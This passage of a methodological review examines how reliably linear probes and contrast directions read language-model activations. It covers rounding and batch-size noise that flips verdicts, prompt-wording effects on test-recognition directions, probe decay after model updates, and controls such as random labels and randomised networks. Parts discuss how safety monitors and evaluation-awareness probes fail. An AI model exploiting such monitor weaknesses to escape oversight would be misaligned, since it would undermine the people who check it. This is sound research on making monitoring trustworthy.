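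The next table shows results when only the batch size changed. The noise column gives the median distance between two runs' activations in Llama at the last prompt token, as a percentage of the activation's length. The other columns pool the available models.

| Format | Noise in Llama | Verdicts that flip at the prompt | Texts whose first generated token differs | Texts that differ at token 20 | Verdicts that flip at token 20 |
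|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.17% | 0.018% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.63% |
| BF16 | 1.3% | 0.143% | 2.1% | 25% | 3.63% |

BF16 was about eight times as noisy as FP16, as expected, because FP16 keeps three more binary digits and 2³ = 8. In FP32, changing the batch size left practically all of Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations bit-for-bit identical, while Gemma's moved by about half a millionth of their length. In FP32, Gemma ran on an L4 GPU and the other two ran on an A100, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model or the chip caused the difference.

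Noise remains even when the number format is fixed. Changing the batch size moved Gemma's BF16 activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% difference between FP32 and BF16 at the same batch size. Both Gemma comparisons used the same GPU, but for the other two models, the FP32 and 16-bit runs used different chips. Khatri's main conclusions hold without those cross-chip comparisons.

The noise also has no consistent direction. In all 224 cases outside FP32, the activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were about equally far from one another. If larger batches pushed activations steadily one way, the distance from 4 to 16 would be the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. Each batch size behaves like a fresh draw of rounding noise, so there is no steady drift for a probe to correct.

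BF16 typically changes activations by about 1% in these tests, but the difference can be larger. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compares one prompt's activations on an Apple GPU with those on a CPU using FP32. When both used FP32, the cosine similarity was 1.000000 at every layer. When the GPU used BF16, the similarity fell to 0.9757 at the worst layer. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 22% of their length.

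### When the format cannot hold the activation

FP16 is more precise than BF16 but has a much smaller range. Its largest number is 65,504. Some of Gemma's activations exceeded this, so the computer stored "NaN" ("not a number") instead.

When Gemma ran in FP16, every hidden state at three of the four depths was NaN, for every dataset, batch size and token position. All the raw scores for the next token were NaN too. The activations after the third layer were still finite at the prompt, but the model had no valid scores to choose a token from, so anything read during generation was meaningless. Khatri discarded all the FP16 results for Gemma, including 96 probes.

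No probe can be robust to FP16 overflow, because the original activation values are lost. BF16 avoids the problem because it has the same range as FP32, though less precision. Software that computes readings should check for NaN and infinite values and return no verdict when it finds them.

### Verdicts on the same text

At the last prompt token, where both runs have processed the same text, 0.076% of verdicts differed across all the pairs of configurations, or about one in 1,300. With FP32 and only the batch size changed, none of the 201,960 pairs of verdicts across all four token positions differed.

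The results fit the flip condition well. Changing the batch size flipped about eight times as many verdicts at the prompt in BF16 as in FP16, and the noise was also about eight times as large. This is expected if scores are spread fairly evenly near the threshold, because noise eight times as large can flip verdicts for activations eight times as far from the boundary. The match is only approximate, since the BF16 figure includes Gemma and the FP16 figure does not.

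Changing the batch size in BF16 flipped 0.14% of the probes' verdicts but 2.1% of the model's next-token choices at the same prompt position, about 15 times the rate. A probe's verdict depends on whether one score passes a threshold, and most scores are well away from it. The next token is whichever of roughly 100,000 candidates scores highest, and the top two scores are often nearly equal.

The factor of 15 probably depends a lot on the tests. Khatri gave the models raw reviews and messages with no instruction, so many continuations were plausible and near-ties were likely. The two classification tasks were fairly easy, which gives probes wide margins. A model answering a factual question with one obvious answer could be much more stable, and a probe for a subtle property could be less stable.

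### Verdicts on generated text

When rounding flips a near-tie between tokens, the two runs continue with different text. A probe that reads a later token gets a different input as well as different rounding. Khatri separated the two effects by checking whether the tokens matched at all four recorded positions.

| Position the probe reads | All verdicts that flip | Flips where the text matched | Flips where the text diverged | Average change in accuracy |
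|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

In the first row, "diverged" refers to text that diverged after the prompt, so both runs still read the same input there.

The flip rate stayed between 0.12% and 0.15% throughout generation where the text matched, but reached 12.9% by token 20 where it had diverged. Diverged texts made up about a fifth of the comparisons at that position and accounted for about 96% of the flips. Their flip rate was between 12.5% and 15.8% whichever numerical setting had changed. The setting mainly affects how often the text diverges, and has little effect on how often diverged text flips the verdict.

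The flip rate on matching text is still about twice the rate at the prompt. One likely reason is that Khatri recorded tokens at only four positions, so two texts could differ between those positions and still count as matching. The probes' accuracy on matching texts also fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at token 20, which suggests that more activations lay close to the boundary at later positions.

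Khatri concludes that the probe is robust and its input is not. This is right about the arithmetic, but a 12.9% flip rate is still a problem for these probes because they are supposed to classify the prompt. A film review is positive or negative whatever the model writes after it, so if two runs give different verdicts on the same review, one must be wrong. If a probe instead classifies the model's own answer, a flip might not be an error, because the correct verdict could differ between the two texts.

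### Why accuracy hides flips

Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 messages twice and 28 verdicts change. If 15 go from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, because most of the changes cancel out. The flip rate counts all 28 changes, so it is 2.8%.

Khatri's results at token 20 were close to this example. The share of verdicts that flipped was about nine times the average change in accuracy, compared with about twice at the prompt. Nearly equal numbers of verdicts flipped in each direction (6,671 and 6,813). AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.0005, because most examples that flipped were near the threshold and the ranking of the others stayed much the same.

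The largest change in accuracy for any probe was 0.47 points at the prompt, or five reviews in a test set of 1,066, and 2.35 points on generated text, or 25 reviews. Accuracy is still the right measure for comparing how well two probes do on average. But if a probe decides whether to block a particular request, a stable average doesn't assure the person who sent it that the verdict on their request is stable. Khatri recommends reporting agreement example by example.

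Other kinds of reading may be more sensitive to rounding than these probes. In BF16, changing the batch size altered some of the nearest neighbours of a typical prompt activation, although the overall arrangement of the activations barely changed. A classifier that relies on the nearest known examples could therefore change its verdict more often.

### Harder tasks and larger changes

Khatri's batch sizes were small compared with those on busy servers, where other kernels might add numbers differently. The counts of individual flips also cover only the final layer and probes trained on FP32 activations. Safety monitors are usually meant to detect something less obvious than spam, and their thresholds are set to give very few false alarms. More of their examples could lie near the threshold, so Khatri's low flip rates may not carry over to them.

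Each probe was also trained only once, so the results can't show whether a flip rate of 0.076% is small compared with the effect of retraining the probe with a different random seed.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) report larger differences between GPUs on a harder task. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, they trained probes to tell correct answers to medical exam questions from incorrect ones. They used BF16 and warn that extracting the activations again on different hardware reproduces their results only to within about 0.02 AUROC, which is 40 times the largest average AUROC change in Khatri's comparisons.

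Several things other than hardware could explain the gap. The medical probes had an average AUROC of only about 0.78 on textbook-style questions, so their scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped much more. Each test set had 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, so an AUROC change of 0.02 means that a net 200 of the 10,000 correct-incorrect pairs switched order. Reproducing the results also involves retraining the probes and choosing the best layer, whereas Khatri applied the same trained probe to both sets of activations.

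A difference of 0.02 is small compared with the study's other uncertainties. The 95% confidence intervals typically extend about 0.06 on either side, and rewriting the questions in a different style lowered AUROC by 0.095 on average. But a difference of 0.02 could still reverse the order of two probes whose scores differ by 0.01.

There is less evidence about rounding in safety probes. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi trained probes to detect harmful content from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, but did not test the method on other models. Khatri and Chan followed up in August 2026 with *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?*, a reproducibility study of safety probes across model families. According to Li and colleagues, it tests both the classification of harmful prompts and the consistency of the extracted activations. In Khatri's summary, batch size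 left prompt activations largely unaffected. This agrees with the later results for prompts, but it does not cover generated text, where nearly all the flips occurred.

Khatri also did not test quantized models. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a study of probes that detect attempts to extract private information, found the probes largely robust to the choice between 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model. As with accuracy, though, overall performance could stay the same while individual verdicts change.

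Some failures to reproduce a probe's results have causes other than rounding. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), saved probes run in a newer software environment roughly matched their published detection rates on five of seven models. One probe's rate fell from 82% to 12% for reasons that remain unclear, and retraining restored it.

By contrast, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every probe result repeats when the GPU, software environment and random seed are fixed. This also required keeping the same training and test examples in every run. Python's built-in hash function can give different values in each new process, so using it to split the examples would have changed the groups between runs.

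### Re-encoding the finished text

Feeding the finished text back through the model removes the largest source of flips, because every later reading uses the same tokens. The numerical setup should also stay the same between passes.

If two laboratories re-encode the same tokens, only rounding can make their verdicts differ, since neither is reading "Queens" where the other reads "New York City". On matching text, the highest flip rate in any of Khatri's comparisons at token 20 was 0.28%, against 12.9% on diverged text overall. If the laboratories also match their hardware, software and batch shape, the remaining differences should disappear. FP32 is a good choice where memory allows, since none of Khatri's FP32 verdicts depended on batch size.

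Li and colleagues used a form of re-encoding to study how well probes predict unsafe answers. They saved each answer that other models had judged for safety, converted it back into tokens, and read activations from the first eight tokens. The safety label and the activations therefore belonged to the same text. If the model had written a new answer for the probe to read, it might have differed from the one that was judged.

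Saving the tokens is safer than saving the text, because a tokenizer may split the text differently from how the model generated it. Small formatting changes matter too. During the work for *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), corrupted line endings changed a result, so the code now checks that prompts are identical byte for byte before scoring them.

If two servers answer a request differently, the probe's verdicts may disagree even after re-encoding. Batch-invariant decoding prevents this when batch size is the only difference between the servers.

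Ong and colleagues found that re-encoding the finished text does not exactly reproduce the activations the model computed while writing it. The difference matters little for a probe whose scores fall far from its threshold, but an investigator who wants to know why a monitor raised an alarm at a particular moment should also save the original score. A monitor that has to stop an answer halfway through can't use re-encoding, because it must act before the text is finished. Its operators can run the same requests under two serving configurations and measure how often the verdict changes for their own task and threshold.

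## How probes and contrast directions are built, and how stable they are

Khatri's experiment measured flip rates for finished probes. Building a probe means choosing prompts, a layer, a token position and a training method, and these choices can change a reading far more than rounding does. In one experiment, rewording the instructions around identical tasks changed whether larger models scored higher on a measure of test recognition.

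### From activations to a score

Probes and contrast directions, the two most common readings, start the same way. A researcher collects prompts with some property and prompts without it, runs the model on each, and saves one activation *h* per prompt.

To build a contrast direction, the researcher averages each set and subtracts:

w = mean(h on positive prompts) − mean(h on negative prompts)

The score of a new prompt is w · h.

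A logistic probe turns a similar score into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here a training program adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce −log p on positive prompts and −log(1 − p) on negative ones, which penalises confident mistakes most. Most methods also penalise large weights.

Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers, and a researcher wants to detect messages that ask for a refund. Longer messages raise both numbers.

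| Message | h | Contrast score | Probe score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, short | (0, −2) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Refund, medium | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Refund, long | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Other, short | (−2, −2) | −4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Other, medium | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Other, long | (2, 2) | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

The averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the contrast direction is (2, 0). With a threshold of 2, halfway between the two average scores, the contrast direction misses the short refund request and wrongly flags the long message about something else. A probe with w = (2, −2) and b = −2 classifies all six correctly.

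The probe gives the second number a weight of −2, even though its average is the same in both sets, because this weight subtracts the effect of length. So a large weight on a number is not evidence that the two kinds of prompt differ in that number.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, place both solutions in one family:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the contrast direction, Σ (the covariance matrix) records how the activations vary within each set, and I is the identity matrix. The formula corrects for this variation when λ is small. When λ is large, Σ has little effect and the formula gives approximately the contrast direction. In the toy example the formula gives (λ + 8/3, −8/3), which points along (1, −1) when λ is close to zero and along (1, 0) when λ is very large.

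Sadeghi and Becker also added these directions to the activations of three models to push them towards truthful or positive text. The best direction for detection was never the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the contrast direction. A vector that strongly changes behaviour may therefore be mediocre for measurement.

### Layer, token position and threshold

A probe at a given layer can be nearly perfect on one kind of statement without measuring truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." These probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, which means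 they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. For arithmetic, accurate probes appeared only in later layers, so a single layer may not work for every subject.

Trying every layer and reporting the best result inflates the score. If a useless probe guessed independently at each of 40 layers on 48 test items, its best layer would get about 66% right on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Choosing the layer beforehand avoids this and can give nearly the same score as the best layer. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each model, and in a later sweep its average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's.

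Researchers usually read activations at the last token of the prompt, because attention lets that position draw on the whole text. Pooling instead combines several positions, by averaging them or taking the largest score. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the last token separated the classes better than the largest score did, for both concepts and all three models. Averaging may work better for a property of a long answer, but it also mixes in every other token in the chosen span, including any instructions.

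The format of the training text also matters. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to statements inside a chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. The chat format also shifted the scores overall, so Sturgeon et al. compared differences between scores rather than raw values.

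Classifying an example with a probe requires a threshold, although computing AUROC does not. A common method is to use held-out examples and set the threshold where, say, 10% of the negative ones are wrongly flagged. If the training program rescaled the activations, the means and standard deviations it used are also part of the probe, because recomputing them on new data would change the scores.

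### How much the prompt contributes

Several research groups have used contrast directions to study whether models recognise tests. They subtract the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, then measure how well the resulting direction separates new examples. The method does not specify the wording of either kind of prompt. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël measured how much that wording matters.

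Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then paired them in every combination to make 36 wrappers around the same task text. Each wrapper yields one contrast direction per model. Noël scored every direction on the same 400 examples, using the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

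The three wrappers below use the same test introduction, which tells the model that an oversight team is watching. They differ only in how they describe ordinary use. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
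| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 wrappers, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within the range Noël found.

With only four models in the correlation, these differences could be due to chance. To check, Noël split the scoring examples in half and computed each wrapper's slope on both halves. The two sets correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of examples in each half. The slopes therefore depend mostly on the wrapper rather than on which examples Noël scored. But both halves used the same four models, so this doesn't show that a wrapper would give the same slope with four other models.

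The directions also depend on the wording. Two directions built with the same wrapper from separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two built with different wrappers had a similarity of 0.37. Only 27% of the variance among the directions was common to all wrappers. About 40% was specific to the test introduction and 32% to the description of ordinary use.

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for psychological tests in 1972. The theory divides the variation in scores among its sources. Here, scores vary because models differ, because some wrappers produce lower scores overall, and because particular wrappers raise the scores of particular models. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

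A coefficient between 0 and 1 expresses how reliably a study can rank the models:

Eρ² = M / (M + MW/k + MI/n + R/kn)

M is the variance between models. MW and MI are the variances that arise because models respond differently to different wrappers and to different scoring items, and R is the remaining variance. The study uses *k* wrappers and *n* blocks of items. A wrapper that raised every model's score equally would not change the ranking, so the formula omits that effect.

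With one wrapper and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018, against a conventional standard of 0.8. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because MW/k stays the same, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.54. The 0.021 limit implies that MW is roughly 47 times M.

Noël recommends about nine wrappers, but that is enough only if models differ as much as their published scores suggest. The published scores of the four Qwen models span 0.102, while their averages over all 36 wrappers span only 0.023. With differences that small, no number of wrappers would raise the coefficient to 0.8 on this set of items. The exact figures come from four models and do not carry over to other families. Across Qwen and two other families, the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. In all three, however, the wrapper affected the ranking more than the choice of items did.

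Logistic probes depend on wording as well. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on six models to identify the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They then removed the opening instruction to reply with only a letter, leaving the probes, questions and options unchanged. Average AUROC fell by 11.1 percentage points, and the share of positive cases that the probes caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell by 23.7 points. Probes that predicted which option the model would choose were much more stable.

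Bakker and Louizos also trained probes on relative representations, which replace an activation's raw numbers with its angles to 300 reference activations. When trained and used on the same model, these probes still lost 8.1 points of AUROC on the shorter prompt. The AUROC of probes transferred from a different model changed by only 1.1 points. The transferred probes scored about 4 points lower than same-model probes on the original prompt, but higher on the shorter one. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that a probe trained and used on one model relies on details of the prompt style that don't carry over.

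### Training runs and training data

A logistic probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so full training should lead to the same probe from any random start. Many recipes stop training before that point. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, trained probes to identify who would leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", using 100 passes through the data and no penalty. For one Gemma model, three random seeds gave 29, 23 and 30 correct answers out of 48. In the main results, which use the first seed, the instruction-tuned version of that model leads by three items, which is less than the seven-item range across seeds.

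Larger datasets usually give steadier scores. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 640 to 1,280 examples per dataset, and the standard deviation of probe AUROC across three seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. The seeds also changed the split between training and test data. When probes for two of the models were applied to a different dataset, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20.

A probe's accuracy can also be stable while its direction changes, because many directions in 2,048 dimensions can perfectly separate 64 training examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) checks for this by retraining the probe 200 times, each time on 32 pairs drawn at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed. It counts the direction as stable if the retrained directions' average cosine similarity with the original is above 0.8.

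A contrast direction needs more examples when the examples are more varied. In Noël's design, the wrapper stayed the same, so a direction built from a single task text had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the one built from the full set. Another group's prompts varied in form, and a direction built from a single item had a similarity of only 0.14 to the full-set direction.

Sparse probes can select neurons arbitrarily when several have the same values. These probes use an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Researchers then treat the few neurons with nonzero weights as the place where the model represents something. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2, so nothing favours one neuron over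 the other. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 4, 2 and 4 respectively, so it favours sharing the weight equally.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently sparse probes select neurons that supposedly signal false answers. Across three sets of questions, their probes selected 22 neurons from Gemma 3 4B, out of 348,160 candidates each time. Of these, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. Retraining on resampled data gave sets with an average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). For two sets of ten neurons, 0.45 means about six in common. When they switched to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed among the top-ranked ones.

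The probes still detected false answers, with an AUROC of up to 0.97 on biomedical questions. The evidence supports using the probes as detectors, but not the claim that these particular neurons are *the* hallucination neurons.

### When the model changes

Finetuning (training an already trained model further on new examples) changes the activations a probe reads. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned models to speak as characters such as Charles Darwin and tested whether the original truth probe still worked. For each of 30 characters, they trained a new probe on the finetuned model, then used both probes to score 14,400 statements in both the original and finetuned models.

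At layer 30, the old and new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, and their scores for the Darwin model had a rank correlation of 0.99. But the average score shifted by 0.32 when the model changed and by 0.40 when the probe changed. A fixed threshold could therefore classify some statements differently even if they stayed in nearly the same order.

The probe was less stable at layer 56, where the similarity was 0.82. The similarity was 0.40 after a more thorough form of character training and 0.58 after training that made the model broadly misaligned. One finding then depended on which probe Sturgeon and colleagues used. Thorough character training lowered the scores of modern truths that people in the character's era rejected, but this appeared only with retrained probes and not with the original one.

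Safety probes can also degrade after ordinary model updates. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two models, then applied the same probes, without retraining, to updated versions of the models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8–3.3% of comparisons after quantization. It fell by at least that much in 43% of comparisons after LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains small additional matrices, and in 54% after LoRA on a quantized model. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes for refusal degraded least.

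Retraining the probes on the updated activations typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there in a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which worked in all 111 comparisons that needed repair.

### Why a thousand reruns are one observation

Suppose a probe classifies 80 of 100 prompts correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. If the numerical setup is fixed, rerunning the probe on the same prompts does not reduce this error, because every run gives the same results. After 1,000 runs, 99,900 of the 100,000 classifications are copies. Using 100,000 as the sample size would give an error of 0.13 points, which is too small because the formula is valid only for independent classifications.

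A standard correction covers both exact copies and partial ones. For *n* observations in groups of *m*, with correlation ρ within each group, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 identical runs of one prompt, n = m = 1,000 and ρ = 1, so the effective number is 1.

The prompts are the sample, because the researcher could have chosen others and wants the conclusions to apply to those too. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language experiments that generalised from a few words to the whole language. Noël makes the same criticism of studies that use a single wrapper. A study with one wrapper and 400 scoring examples has many observations of how one direction performs, but only one observation of how the choice of wrapper affects that performance.

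Distinct prompts can also be partial copies of one another. Lu and colleagues' 48 sentences are translations of 16 originals into three languages. If the correlation within each group of three translations were 0.5, the 48 sentences would provide as much information as 24 independent ones. To account for such correlation, they resampled whole groups when calculating their confidence intervals, which were 23 to 42 percentage points wide.

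Duan's 43% failure rate for probes after LoRA comes from 720 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40–47%. These comparisons include five versions of each probe, trained on overlapping data, and cover only two models, so the interval understates the uncertainty about how often probes would fail on other models.

### Which choices to fix in advance

Noël processed the activations in 12 ways, all consistent with the published description of one method. They differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single source.

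A researcher can also change the criterion for success after seeing the result. Noël's first analysis required a wrapper's slope to have the same sign in both halves of the data at least 75% of the time, but it did so only 70% of the time. Noël then revised the criterion to count only the steepest quarter of the slopes, and the study passed. Noël discloses the change and bases the final conclusion on the correlation between the slopes, which kept its original threshold.

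For a reading to count as a measurement, the researcher should fix these choices before seeing the final test results:

- **Prompts:** the positive and negative examples, every wrapper, and the exact formatting.
- **Position:** the layer, the token positions and the pooling method, or a rule for choosing them on separate data.
- **Training:** the rescaling, the penalty, the stopping rule and the number of seeds.
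- **Sign and threshold:** which end of the scale means "yes", and where the cut-off lies. Noël's score is the distance from an AUROC of 0.5, so a direction that ranks tests above ordinary use and one that ranks them below can score the same.
- **Model version:** the weights to which the probe applies, and the updates that require a new check.
- **Analysis:** the size of difference that matters, and whether the independent units are prompts, groups of prompts, wrappers or models.

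Researchers can still experiment freely with all of these on one set of prompts, as long as they compute the final figures on prompts they didn't use to make the choices.

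## Controls that test what a reading measures

Fixing every choice in advance keeps a researcher from picking the best result afterwards, but a reading that repeats perfectly can still mislead. In an early version of the analysis for the study of activation transfer between models, Cárdenas Piepereit compared how similarly a model represents two words. The cosine similarity was near 1.000, the maximum, for essentially any pair, including random ones.

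The cause was the vector at the first token, which in these models is very large and hardly depends on the text, so it dominates any average over token positions. Suppose it is (1000, 0, 0) for every text, and the next token's vector is (0, 3, 0) in one text and (0, 0, 3) in another. The averages are (500, 1.5, 0) and (500, 0, 1.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.99999. Without the first token, the similarity is 0. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore left the first token out of the average.

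Large activations also distorted a comparison between two models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is an index from 0 to 1 of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Untrained copies with random weights should score lower than the trained models, because they have learned nothing. At the middle layers, the opposite happened:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
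| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the inverted scores to a few dimensions with very large values, which affect CKA and Procrustes more in trained models. The last measure counts how many of each word's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. It depends only on the ranking of distances, so extreme values affect it less.

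The table is good evidence that CKA failed here. It is weaker evidence that the neighbour measure is right, because Cárdenas Piepereit chose that measure after seeing these results.

Another control in the same study used 12 pairs of synonyms that look nothing alike. Only one of the four models, Mistral-7B, represented the words in each pair as more similar than chance at every layer tested. The other models did better on words that only share a topic, so their similarity scores may reflect which words occur together in training text.

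### Random labels

A control keeps one suspected source of a high score and removes the property of interest. If the score stays high, the suspected source may explain it.

A probe might learn the task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

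| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 points on the random one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

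*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the best strategy in the control task is pure memorisation, unlike in natural language. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it the least selective method in the comparison by that measure, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations carry information about which word is present, so random labels attached to words are not independent of the activations. A high control score can therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe.

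More recent work adapts the random labels to the shortcut a probe seems likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone can't explain their scores.

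### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to have no relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set randomly. A probe on the model's activations still classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance.

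They propose running the same analysis on many randomised networks. If *B* is the number of these networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small set can reach the usual 5% standard.

One test compared probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 100 randomised copies of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing. None did significantly better than the probes on the randomised copies, though the later layers showed a trend in that direction. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

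A layer can fail this test and still contain the information, because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. A word like "terrible" still leaves a recognisable trace. The comparison measures what training added. Méloux and colleagues show this with a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In Pythia-160M, a small model, the starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The model represents geography, but much of what the probe finds was already in the starting vectors.

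Méloux and colleagues list several controls besides randomising the weights, including shuffled labels, partly trained models and random rotations of the activations. The choice of control matters. A rotation, for example, would normally leave a linear probe's accuracy unchanged, because the probe can rotate its weights to match.

Permutation tests keep the trained model and shuffle the data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* applies one to a published contrast direction for test recognition, which is the average of activation differences over 204 questions. Noël randomly reversed the signs of these differences before averaging them, so that the result had no consistent content. Across four models and two prompt formats, the randomised directions reached 70–116% of the published scores. Only three of the eight published scores cleared Noël's margin of two standard deviations.

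More generally, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which question an explanation answers, how much error remains, how uncertain the result is, and whether a different explanation fits equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider the last of these the deepest problem, and random networks don't help with it.

### Word counts and unfamiliar datasets

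If a simple count of the words in a text, which uses no activations, predicts the label as well as a probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words.

Some published readings fail to beat a simple text-based control. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a word-count classifier predicted the strength of the evidence for medical claims better than the models' activations did, with a score of 78.9. Adding the activations to the word counts lowered the score by 5.6 points on average and helped for none of the 22 models. The activations did beat a baseline of claim length, hedging and word frequency by 11.3 points, so the reading would have looked better if that weaker baseline had been the only control.

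Word counts alone detect some concepts better than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they detected toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safety training with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. For sentiment, they reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for activations, because phrases like "not bad" mean something different from what their words mean separately.

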